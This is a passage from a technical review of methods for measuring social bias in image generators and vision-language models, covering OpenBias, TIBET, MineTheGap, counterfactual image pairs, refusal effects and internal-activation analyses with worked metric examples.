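*OpenBias* (2024) starts from a collection of captions. For each caption, a language model proposes ways in which pictures of it might be biased, each with a question and a list of possible answers. For "a doctor reading a chart", it might propose gender, with the question "What is the doctor's gender?" and the answers "male" and "female". The program discards proposals about anything the caption already specifies, since pictures of "a woman reading a chart" should all show a woman.

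An image generator then makes ten pictures from each of 100 captions per proposed bias. A question-answering model chooses an answer for every picture, and the program drops the "unknown" answers. The score is 1 − *H*, where *H* is the normalised entropy that Hamidieh and colleagues used for CLIP, here calculated from the share of pictures with each answer. An even spread scores 0, and identical answers score 1. If two possible answers are split 90 to 10, the entropy is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so the score is 0.53.

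The score also depends on how many answers the language model lists, because a longer list raises the largest possible entropy. If the language model had added "non-binary" as a third answer and the question-answering model never chose it, the score would change even though the entropy of the chosen answers stayed the same.

| Split of answers | Score with two answers listed | Score with three listed |
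|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 100 to 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same pictures can therefore look balanced or moderately biased. Small samples also raise the score. If a generator shows women and men equally often, ten pictures usually won't split exactly five to five, so the average score for a single caption will be about 0.08 rather than 0. Pooling the answers from all 100 captions nearly removes this error, but it can hide real biases. If half the captions always produce men and the other half always produce women, the pooled score is 0, even though each caption scores 1.

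To check the question-answering model, the researchers compared its answers on gender, age and race with FairFace's. A fixed audit could have counted these attributes anyway, so the comparison is less informative about the unfamiliar biases the method is meant to find. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by members of the same team, also estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to a bias.

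### Counterfactual prompts in TIBET

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) analyses one prompt at a time, because the biases worth measuring differ between prompts. GPT-3.5 first lists the axes along which the images may be biased. For "a philosopher", it listed seven, including gender, culture, attire and facial expression. It then writes several counterfactuals for each axis, which are versions of the prompt with one concept changed, such as "a female philosopher". The generator makes 48 images from the original prompt and 48 from each counterfactual, so a prompt with seven axes and four counterfactuals per axis requires 1,392 images.

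A question-answering model, MiniGPT-v2, captions each image and answers questions about the axes. The program counts the words in its output, merges synonyms, and compares the original images with those for each counterfactual:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w_i')}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w_i')}$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_i'$ are the number of times word *i* occurs per image in the two sets. The result, the concept association score, is 1 if the words match completely and 0 if the sets share no words.

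Suppose the answers for "a philosopher" are "man" for 90% of the images and "woman" for 10%, while the male counterfactual produces only men and the female one only women. The similarity of the original set is 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82, to the male set and 0.1 / 1.9, or 0.05, to the female set. Dividing the average distance of these similarities from their mean by the largest possible distance, then taking the square root, gives the bias score, which is 0.87 here. With an even split, both similarities are 0.33 and the score is 0.

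This score depends only on how much the similarities differ, so a missing counterfactual can hide a bias. If a generator always depicts philosophers as Greek and the language model lists only Chinese, Nigerian and Native American counterfactuals, the images may be about equally dissimilar to all three. The cultural bias would then score close to zero.

The word counts can also reveal intersectional biases. The ratio of men to women was higher in images of pharmacists in Asia and Africa than in images for the neutral prompt, and lower in images of pharmacists in Europe.

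#### Comparing TIBET with human judgments

Chinchure and colleagues first tested whether people agree with the proposed axes. For each of 100 prompts, crowd workers saw ten axes, some from GPT-3.5 and some chosen at random, and judged which could lead to bias. They accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's proposals. But GPT-3.5 had proposed only 54% of all the axes they accepted, though it had proposed 87% of the accepted axes that concerned common social biases such as gender and age. The workers saw the prompts but not the images, so these figures reflect the biases people expect rather than those the images contain.

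In a second study, people looked at ten images per prompt and rated the strength of each social bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with TIBET's scores, which compare images by words. The correlation fell to 0.07 when the researchers compared the images by their CLIP embeddings instead. This moderately supports the word-based score, but only for familiar social biases, because the researchers had left out other biases that people did not judge reliably.

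A third study tested MiniGPT-v2, which named 82.8% of the concepts that people recognised in sets of images. The researchers therefore estimated its error rate at about 18%. In simulations, errors at this rate changed the bias score by 13%. However, the simulations assumed that errors are independent between images, so they don't cover a consistent error such as DeepFace's tendency to mistake women for men.

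### How MineTheGap searches for prompts

OpenBias and TIBET need someone to supply the captions or prompts. *MineTheGap* searches for biased prompts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the program scores the bias of each. The language model then writes two related prompts for each of the five most biased. For example, "a doctor" might lead to "a nurse" and "a dentist". These ten prompts and five new random ones form the next round. The program keeps a record of the most biased prompts found so far.

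To score a prompt, the program generates 15 images and has the language model write 15 variations that fill in details the prompt leaves open, such as "a female doctor" or "a doctor in a clinic". A search of 25 rounds therefore takes 5,625 images. CLIP measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every variation *i* and image *j*, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\operatorname{mean}(S)}$$

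The first term uses the best-matching image for each variation and is low when some variations have no good match. The second uses the best-matching variation for each image and is low when some images match none of the variations. *Q* takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so that a few odd variations don't determine the result. A lower score means more bias.

For a smaller example, take two variations, "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and two images, and let *Q* be the lowest value. Suppose similarity is 0.30 when the gender matches and 0.22 when it doesn't. If one image shows a man and the other a woman, every best match is 0.30 and the average similarity is 0.26, so the score is 0.30 / 0.26, or 1.15. If both show men, the best match for "a female doctor" is only 0.22, so the numerator falls to 0.26 and the score is 1.

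#### What the score measures

The researchers compared the score with US labour statistics for 40 professions. Its ranking of the professions had a correlation of 0.72 with how one-sided each job is. The correlation for OpenBias was 0.64, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers built the variations for this test from combinations of gender and race, so the test validates the score only for attributes chosen in advance.

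In the open search, people's characteristics matter much less. Of 15 published variations for "A photo of a doctor", one specifies a man, one a woman, and none a race. The others mostly add places, tools or activities. Because the score uses the fourth-lowest value, the absence of women would by itself change it very little. The researchers sorted the biases they found into 15 categories. Biases about settings were the most common, followed by those about nature. To find social biases, they changed the language model's instructions so that it wrote prompts about people and varied gender, race and age.

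People generally agreed that the search found less varied images. In each of 40 comparisons, 30 participants saw images for a prompt from the search and for a random prompt, and chose the set that seemed less biased. The majority chose the random prompt's images in 36 comparisons. The difference in scores correlated with the votes at 0.71, though this may be slightly too high, because the fourth-lowest value was also the setting that gave the highest correlation.

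By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased of four generators, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased. Vice and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Their metrics come from an earlier paper, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), which also aims to measure bias without choosing its type in advance. These metrics count unrequested objects as a fault, whereas MineTheGap gives better scores to images that vary in whatever the prompt leaves open. A generator that adds a different background object to every picture would score badly on Vice and colleagues' metrics and well on MineTheGap.

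#### Biases that OpenBias missed

MineTheGap also ran OpenBias on 200 prompts from its own search and on ordinary captions. For a person holding a hot dog with onions, OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, which had no answer because the images showed no identifiable person. For a person wearing purple and black striped socks, its only question was about the socks' colour, so it did not detect that the images showed nothing but socks. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it proposed questions about the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded them because the caption specified both. MineTheGap's variations placed the basket in a cabin, among succulents or on a stone wall, which revealed how little the setting changed in the images.

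These examples show that closed questions miss any difference nobody asks about. They don't show that OpenBias misses important social biases, since a generator that always zooms in on socks is harmless. The comparison also favors MineTheGap, because it uses prompts that MineTheGap selected with its own score.

### Steering a language model toward biased prompts

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender or race but produce images of mostly one group. The researchers choose the group in advance, so the method can find new prompts but not new kinds of bias. It can test whether a generator that developers have corrected for bias is still balanced on prompts they didn't use to correct it.

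A language model writes each prompt piece by piece. At every step, the program keeps several unfinished versions, extends each in several ways and retains those with the highest value of

$$J = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, \epsilon_i)\right)$$

*P(s)* is the probability that the language model gives to the text *s*, and including it keeps the text readable. The second part is the probability that the image will show group *a*, averaged over *K* runs with different random noise $\epsilon_i$. Simple classifiers estimate this probability from activity inside the image generator. A higher λ puts more weight on bias and less on natural wording.

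The researchers produced 100 prompts per method, removed those that revealed the gender, and generated ten images from each remaining prompt. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions, one with extra training and one using DiffLens, which adjusts the model while it generates. The table shows the share of images with the target gender.

| Target | Generator | Language model alone | Language model told to use subtle bias | Guided search |
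|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Original | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Men | Extra training | 59% | 73% | 76% |
| Men | DiffLens | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Women | Original | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| Women | Extra training | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Women | DiffLens | 56% | 65% | 71% |

The guided search clearly helped on the original generator, especially for women. On the generator given extra training to correct bias, it did hardly better than telling the language model to use subtle bias, and for White people it did worse, at 40% compared with 54%. The extra training had not removed the male skew. Prompts from the unguided language model still produced 59% men, compared with 49% for a standard set of occupation prompts.

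Averages can also hide biases. With that standard set, the original generator produced 53% men overall, which Plitsis and colleagues attribute to opposite biases cancelling out across occupations.

The shares from the guided search don't estimate how biased ordinary use would be, since the program looks for extreme cases. Some of its prompts also describe clothing typical of one gender, so a generator that shows a woman may be following the prompt reasonably. A fairer test would separate these prompts from those that mention only a mood or an activity. An older technique, which optimises the prompt's words directly, is even less useful for audits because most of its prompts were gibberish and at least 93% revealed the gender.

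### What each method requires

OpenBias, TIBET and MineTheGap use only finished images, so an auditor could apply them to a commercial generator, though this would mean paying for many requests. The guided search also needs access to the generator's internal activity, which closed products don't provide.

| Method | Someone must supply | Images | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenBias* | Captions | 1,000 per proposed bias | FairFace labels and a user study |
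| Chinchure and colleagues | A prompt | 48 for the prompt and for each counterfactual | Three user studies |
| *MineTheGap* | Nothing, or a type of bias | 15 per candidate prompt | Labour statistics and 1,200 user responses |
| Plitsis and colleagues | A target group | 10 per finished prompt, plus runs during the search | Separate image classifiers |

All four methods depend on a language model to suggest what could vary. Repeating them with a different language model is only a partial check. MineTheGap found similar prompts with three language models, which could mean that the biases are real or that the models miss similar things.

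### When sameness is harmless

An automatic score can show that images are alike, but not whether the similarity matters. MineTheGap found that FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. When restricted to people, the same search found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell produced only male scientists. Chinchure and colleagues call harmless patterns "incidental correlations". If a generator shows programmers as men with glasses, they would class the gender as a societal bias and the glasses as incidental.

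Incidental correlations make images less varied, which may frustrate users, but an audit for discrimination has to exclude them. Smith and colleagues therefore classify OpenBias as a measure of bias, not fairness, and someone still has to decide which of the patterns it reports are unfair.

### Newer methods

Some later methods replace the fixed list of answers with free descriptions. *AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to find biases in images, including details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo. On its own benchmark, it detected biases with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The benchmark favours AutoDebias because annotators kept only images with a clear target bias, and OpenBias was built to measure patterns across large sets of images, not fine details.

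*ContextBias* (2026) combines fixed and open questions. GPT-5-mini labels most attributes from a set list but describes clothing, objects and activities in free text. The program then groups similar descriptions, such as "lab coat" and "white medical coat", and counts them. Researchers therefore don't have to list every garment in advance, but the counts depend on which descriptions the program treats as equivalent. If it merged "lab coat" with "nurse's uniform", the counts could hide a difference in how the image generator dresses men and women.

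*RAIGen* (2026) looks for attributes that a generator has learned to represent but rarely shows, rather than those that dominate its images. Such an attribute may never appear in a sample of generated images, so a question-answering model can't detect it there. OpenBias can register its absence only if the language model listed the attribute as a possible answer.

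## Tests for models that describe images and answer questions

Large vision-language models (LVLMs) answer in words, so bias can appear in the gender a caption mentions, the salary a model guesses for someone, or the job it gives a character in a story. The first tests for this kind of bias were for models that could only write captions.

### Captions that guess gender from the scene

Early captioning models often named a person's gender using little visual evidence from the person. In *Women also Snowboard* (2018), Hendricks, Burns and colleagues found that these models relied too much on the setting and exaggerated the biases in their training data. In one example from the full-length paper, different versions of a model described the same motorcyclist as a man, a woman and a person.

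Hendricks and colleagues tried to correct gender errors in image descriptions with a model called Equalizer. Its training pushes the probabilities of "man" and "woman" closer together when something covers the person in the picture, and rewards a confident choice when the person is visible. Equalizer made fewer gender errors than earlier models.

Even with the right gender word, the rest of a caption can follow a stereotype. A model might write that a woman is cooking and that a man is standing in a kitchen, although the two pictures are nearly the same. To measure this, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, masked the gender words and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remained. The leakage score is

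$$\mathrm{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbb{1}[\text{guess } i \text{ is correct}]$$

where *N* is the number of captions and $s_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its guess. A second classifier, trained on captions that people wrote for the same pictures, gives the human score $\mathrm{LIC}_D$. The model amplifies bias if $\mathrm{LIC}_M - \mathrm{LIC}_D$ is positive. People use more varied words than models do, which would give the second classifier extra clues, so the researchers first blanked out any word in the human captions that the model never used.

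Suppose the classifier guesses correctly for 60% of the human captions, with an average confidence of 0.7 on those correct guesses, and for 70% of the model's captions, with an average confidence of 0.8. Multiplying accuracy by confidence gives scores of 0.42 and 0.56, so the model adds 0.14. Blind guessing at a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

By this measure, Equalizer amplified gender bias. It had learned to choose the gender word more carefully, but the other words in its captions revealed more about gender than those in captions written by people. The two results are compatible because leakage and gender errors measure different things, and *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) uses them as separate measures. Leakage doesn't show that a caption is unfair, because a word like "dress" can reveal a lot about gender and still describe the picture accurately.

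*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six recent LVLMs on captioning 2,130 pictures from the COCO dataset. Each model's gender error rates for women and men differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. However, a caption without any gender word counted as correct, so a model could score well by always writing "person".

### Comparing two versions of one scene

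A counterfactual pair test shows a model two versions of one scene that differ only in one attribute, such as the person's perceived gender. Researchers ask the same question about both images and compare the answers. This avoids a problem with ordinary photographs of women and men, which also differ in clothing, background and other details that can change a model's answer.

Suppose a model sees 100 pairs of pictures of hospital workers and has to say whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. These are invented results:

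| Answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| "Doctor" for both | 55 |
| "Doctor" only for the man | 25 |
| "Doctor" only for the woman | 5 |
| "Nurse" for both | 15 |

The model calls 80% of the men and 60% of the women doctors. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the 30 pairs with different answers, since (25 − 5) / 100 = 0.20. If neither gender had an advantage, those pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tests. Equal rates don't prove that gender has no effect. If the 30 pairs had split 15 to 15, the gap would be zero even though changing the person's gender still changed 30% of the answers.

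Making such pairs by hand is slow, so *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) generated them with Stable Diffusion. It combined 260 occupations with words for race, gender and physical characteristics, and used a technique that keeps most of the picture the same when a word in the prompt changes. It kept 170,832 of the 5.4 million generated images, in 13,824 matched sets. In a hand-checked sample, 97.5% of the images matched their captions.

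They used the images to test six models that match images with text, not LVLMs. For a neutral prompt such as "a construction worker", they retrieved the closest images and calculated skew as the logarithm of each group's share of those images divided by its equal share. If White men filled three of 12 places instead of an equal share of one, their skew would be ln 3, or about 1.1. All six models had substantial skew, and it was highest for combinations of race and gender. CLIP was among the least skewed, but this comparison is partly circular because they had also used CLIP to filter the images. The filter kept only sets in which CLIP could recognise enough of the intended attributes, so the people may look more typical of their group than people in real photographs.

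Howard, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to LVLMs in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, asking them the same open-ended question about every picture in a set. A larger study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), tested five open models and one commercial one. Most answers were harmless, but a few were highly offensive. A small test could easily miss such answers, and an average over all answers would hide them.

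### Changing only the face

Generated pictures can contain artefacts that change a model's answers, as Xu found with scorers. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. The researchers used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. The tool changed the face and kept the clothing, pose, lighting and background the same. In the researchers' checks, 97.9% of the 480 edited images showed the intended race and gender.

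To show why this control matters, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate people's salaries from these images and from uncontrolled photographs in an earlier benchmark, VisBias. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from the answers for everyone. The difference was about 12 times as large with the uncontrolled photographs for Middle Eastern people, and about five times as large for Black people. Much of the apparent reaction to race in ordinary photographs may therefore be a reaction to clothes or surroundings. However, the two sets of images show different people, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of context exactly. For education, the difference for Black people was larger in the controlled images, so context can also hide a disparity.

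In another test, researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked them who earned more, who was more educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked each question twice with the order reversed, and discarded the pair if the choice changed or the model didn't answer. The models generally chose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. Gemini's income choices were especially one-sided. In match-ups between two groups, it chose the same group about 93% of the time on average.

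Forced choices can make a slight preference look extreme, because a model that slightly favors one face may still choose it every time. When models had to give a salary in dollars for a face and a written biography, gender gaps were usually smaller, though they could be large for chief executives. The question format can also reverse the result. GPT-5 tended to choose men as more educated when comparing two faces, but gave women higher education levels when shown one face at a time.

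The edits can also change a person's apparent age or expression, and a man's face on a body in women's clothes may be an unusual input for a model. Chen and colleagues checked several such problems and found that their main results held. Because only the face is changed, the test misses any bias that depends on hair or clothing.

### When refusals hide bias

Many LVLMs decline to answer questions about a person's job or character. This can be the right response, but it leaves less evidence of bias, and the remaining answers may not be typical. Suppose a model would call 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men secretaries, and the rest chief executives. A safety filter blocks 50 of the "secretary" answers for women and 10 of those for men. In the remaining answers, the model calls 10 of 50 women and 10 of 90 men secretaries, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 9. The model's associations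 haven't changed, and the bias now appears in the refusal rates of 50% for women and 10% for men.

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows three of the five models.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | InternVL3.5-38B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
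| SB-Bench | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 71% |
| PAIRS | 52% | 81% | 61% |

They counted answers such as "unsure" as refusals, which makes the first row look worse than it is. SB-Bench offers an "unknown" option that is correct when the evidence is insufficient, so many of these "refusals" are probably correct answers.

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues gave 20 models tasks that have nothing to do with the person shown. They attached a face from the FairFace dataset with the words "I've attached my photo", then asked for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as "linear algebra", or the answer to an exam question. A model should give the same kinds of answers whoever the user appears to be. None of the requests led to a refusal in the researchers' checks.

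For stories, they extracted each character's job, education, personality and other traits, and calculated how unevenly each trait was distributed across the user groups:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|P(a) - \tfrac{1}{G}\right|}{1 - \tfrac{1}{G}} \times 100$$

Here *G* is the number of groups and *P(a)* is the share of stories with that trait that were written for group *a*. If 80% of the stories about nurses are for women and 20% for men, the score is 60. GPT-5's average gender score of 14.5 is equivalent to a split of about 57 to 43. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest score, 48.0, equivalent to 74 to 26.

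These averages can exaggerate bias because rare traits produce uneven splits by chance. Even if a model ignores the photo, the expected score for a job mentioned in only ten stories is about 25. A model that invents a larger number of unusual jobs could therefore look more biased. Shuffling the photo labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of the measured bias is noise. Chance doesn't easily explain the direction of the results, though, because GPT-4o's stories matched familiar stereotypes, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female ones.

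Hirota and colleagues argue that this can't be harmless personalisation, because a face reveals nothing about the user's interests. But a model may first give the character the user's gender, which they accept as harmless, and then choose a stereotypical job for that gender. Specifying the character's gender in the prompt would separate these two steps.

Bias was much smaller in the other tasks. Most models' gender scores for explanations were between 2 and 5, but an unbiased model would score nearly 2 by chance, even with 2,000 comparisons per subject. For exams, GPT-5's gender score of 0.5 is equivalent to accuracies of about 90.5% and 89.6%. Models with more bias in one task did not reliably have more in another (correlations from −0.11 to 0.21).

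### Fixed and adaptive questions

Most benchmarks use the same questions for every model. VisoGender, for example, has photographs of people in 23 occupations, some alone and some with another person. The model completes a phrase such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope", and researchers compare the probabilities of "his" and "her". Xiang and colleagues found large differences between models on this test. In photographs of one person, MiniCPM-o 2.6 made errors 27.5 points more often for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision made errors 13 points more often for men. Both had almost no gender gap in COCO captions.

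The result also depends on what else is in the prompt. After eight examples that all showed women, MiniCPM's gap reversed, and its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. A fixed benchmark therefore tests the model with one kind of prompt, and it may behave differently in a longer conversation.

*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts its questions to the model being tested. Each question asks about a harmful trait that the picture can't reveal, so the correct answer is an option such as "cannot determine", offered alongside "yes" and "no". A language model writes 2,000 questions with matching picture descriptions, and an image generator makes pictures from the descriptions. The researchers then train the language model to write more questions like those the tested model answered "yes" or "no", and repeat the process. Finally, a second language model rewrites each question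 three times, using the tested model's earlier answers.

| Accuracy on questions about age | First questions | After two rounds of training | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 91.4% | 83.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.1% | 82.0% | 51.3% |

Rewriting causes most of the drop, but training makes the rewriting more effective. Without the training, the total drops were 12 to 29 points instead of 40 to 48.

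Some rewrites change what a question means. In one example, a question about whether a person has difficulty learning new technology eventually becomes one about whether a volunteer would expect the person to need more help than others. Someone could answer "yes" to the final question because they expect the volunteer to be prejudiced. The researchers checked 500 questions in each category by hand and accepted 95.2% overall, but such changes may still cause some of the drop.

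The accuracy score also doesn't compare groups. A model that answers "no" to every question scores 0%, even though it treats everyone alike and never assigns anyone a harmful trait. Low scores, such as 12.9% for Llama 3.2 11B, could therefore reflect a general tendency not to choose "cannot determine" rather than bias against a particular group. Counterfactual pairs would distinguish between the two.

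To compare models, Li and colleagues also built a fixed set of 55,204 picture-question pairs by running the process against five open models. Here are the average accuracies of some other models on this set and on two existing benchmarks:

| Model | SB-Bench | VLBiasBench | DeepBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.1% | 77.9% | 87.2% |
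| InternVL3-8B | 80.6% | 91.1% | 70.4% |

DeepBiasBench was the hardest benchmark for six of the seven models in the full comparison, but for the strongest models it was only slightly harder than the others. Its questions were not adapted to the tested models, so the scores don't show how those models would perform against the full adaptive process. Like the guided search for biased prompts, that process is designed to find failures, so its results don't represent performance in ordinary use.

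### Measuring gender inside a model

A model may represent gender internally even when its answer doesn't mention it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested this in four open models, using generated pictures of people whose faces were hidden, with 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three models almost never mentioned gender, and the fourth, LLaVA, mentioned it in a minority of answers. When told to guess "male" or "female", all four chose "male" far more often than expected from US labour statistics.

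| Occupation | Women in US workforce | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The researchers took the models' internal activations for each small patch of the picture and converted them into a form comparable with word embeddings. For each patch, they found the 20 closest words in a list of male and female terms, scored each female term +1 and each male term −1, and averaged the scores. A patch whose closest words are 14 female and six male terms scores 0.4. The score for a whole picture uses the 5% of patches with the strongest associations.

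Activations for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association weakened sharply in the last layers. Male associations usually lasted through the final layer. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning had a milder form of the same pattern, so later training probably strengthened it but didn't create it.

The researchers then tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. In one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, they removed the direction that separates female from male words. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. With only 20 pictures per occupation, these drops represent seven pictures of nurses and four of teachers. In a second test, adding a female direction changed some "male" guesses to "female",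 but adding a random direction of equal strength did not. This is good evidence that the internal association affects the answer.

This finding is weaker evidence that the models suppress an accurate impression of a woman, because the pictures have no correct answer about gender. A person checked them for visible signs of gender, but the image generator may still have given the figures masculine builds. Real photographs gave similar results, but the researchers tested only two sets and used ten pictures from each to analyze the models' internal activations.

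Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked eight models a question about each picture, such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", then asked it again with the wrong gender word. During the second question, they partly replaced the activations of one layer at a time with those from the first question and measured how the preference for "yes" changed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET photographs, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect of changing the word, compared with 33% for the first language layer and about 35% for the image layers. In InstructBLIP, the image layers accounted for almost none of the effect.

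These percentages reflect correct recognition of gender as well as bias. If the photograph shows a female nurse, a model should be less likely to answer "yes" when asked about a male nurse. The figure for LLaVA's image layers is especially hard to interpret because the image encoder receives only the picture, so changing a word in the question shouldn't change the encoder's activations.

The method was also of little use for reducing bias. When Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, the size of a layer's measured effect correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much the bias score changed, and weakening the layer with the second-largest effect hardly changed the score. Weakening the image layers changed it more, but possibly only because it made the model worse at processing images.

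### Where the methods agree

The best-supported finding is that models associate men with better-paid and stereotypically male work. This association appears when only the face changes, when the photo supposedly shows the user, and when the person's gender is hidden. Good evidence also shows that models infer gender from surroundings and clothes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved their association with men, which is consistent with the early captioning errors.

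Which models appear most biased depends on the test. Hirota and colleagues found less bias in commercial models than in open ones, and commercial models generally did better on DeepBiasBench. But in the income comparisons by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini made more one-sided choices than Llama and Qwen.

### Image encoder or language model?

Researchers also disagree about which part of an LVLM causes its bias. *ViD* (2026) attributes gender errors, such as labeling a female guard as male, to the language model, whose learned associations can override the picture. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the bias to the image encoder. When they gave Qwen2-VL the word "nurse" without a picture, the female association grew stronger in the last layers instead of weakening.

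That comparison shows that the model processes pictures and words differently, but not that the encoder causes the bias. The weakening happens inside the language model's layers, after the encoder has finished. The language model may have learned to treat visual information this way.

Earlier work comes closer to separating the two. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, Weng and colleagues (2024) changed whole components of a model and traced gender bias to the image encoder. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* compares LVLMs with the language models inside them. This comparison can show whether adding images changes the bias, but not whether the image encoder or its connection to the language model is responsible.

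None of the 2026 studies cleanly separates the effect of the image encoder from that of the language model. A more direct test would pair each of two image encoders with each of two language models and give all four combinations the same face-only pairs. If the gap between men and women changed with the encoder but not with the language model, the encoder would be the more likely source. Researchers would have to train the component connecting the encoder to the language model separately for each combination, and repeat that training several times to rule out chance differences.
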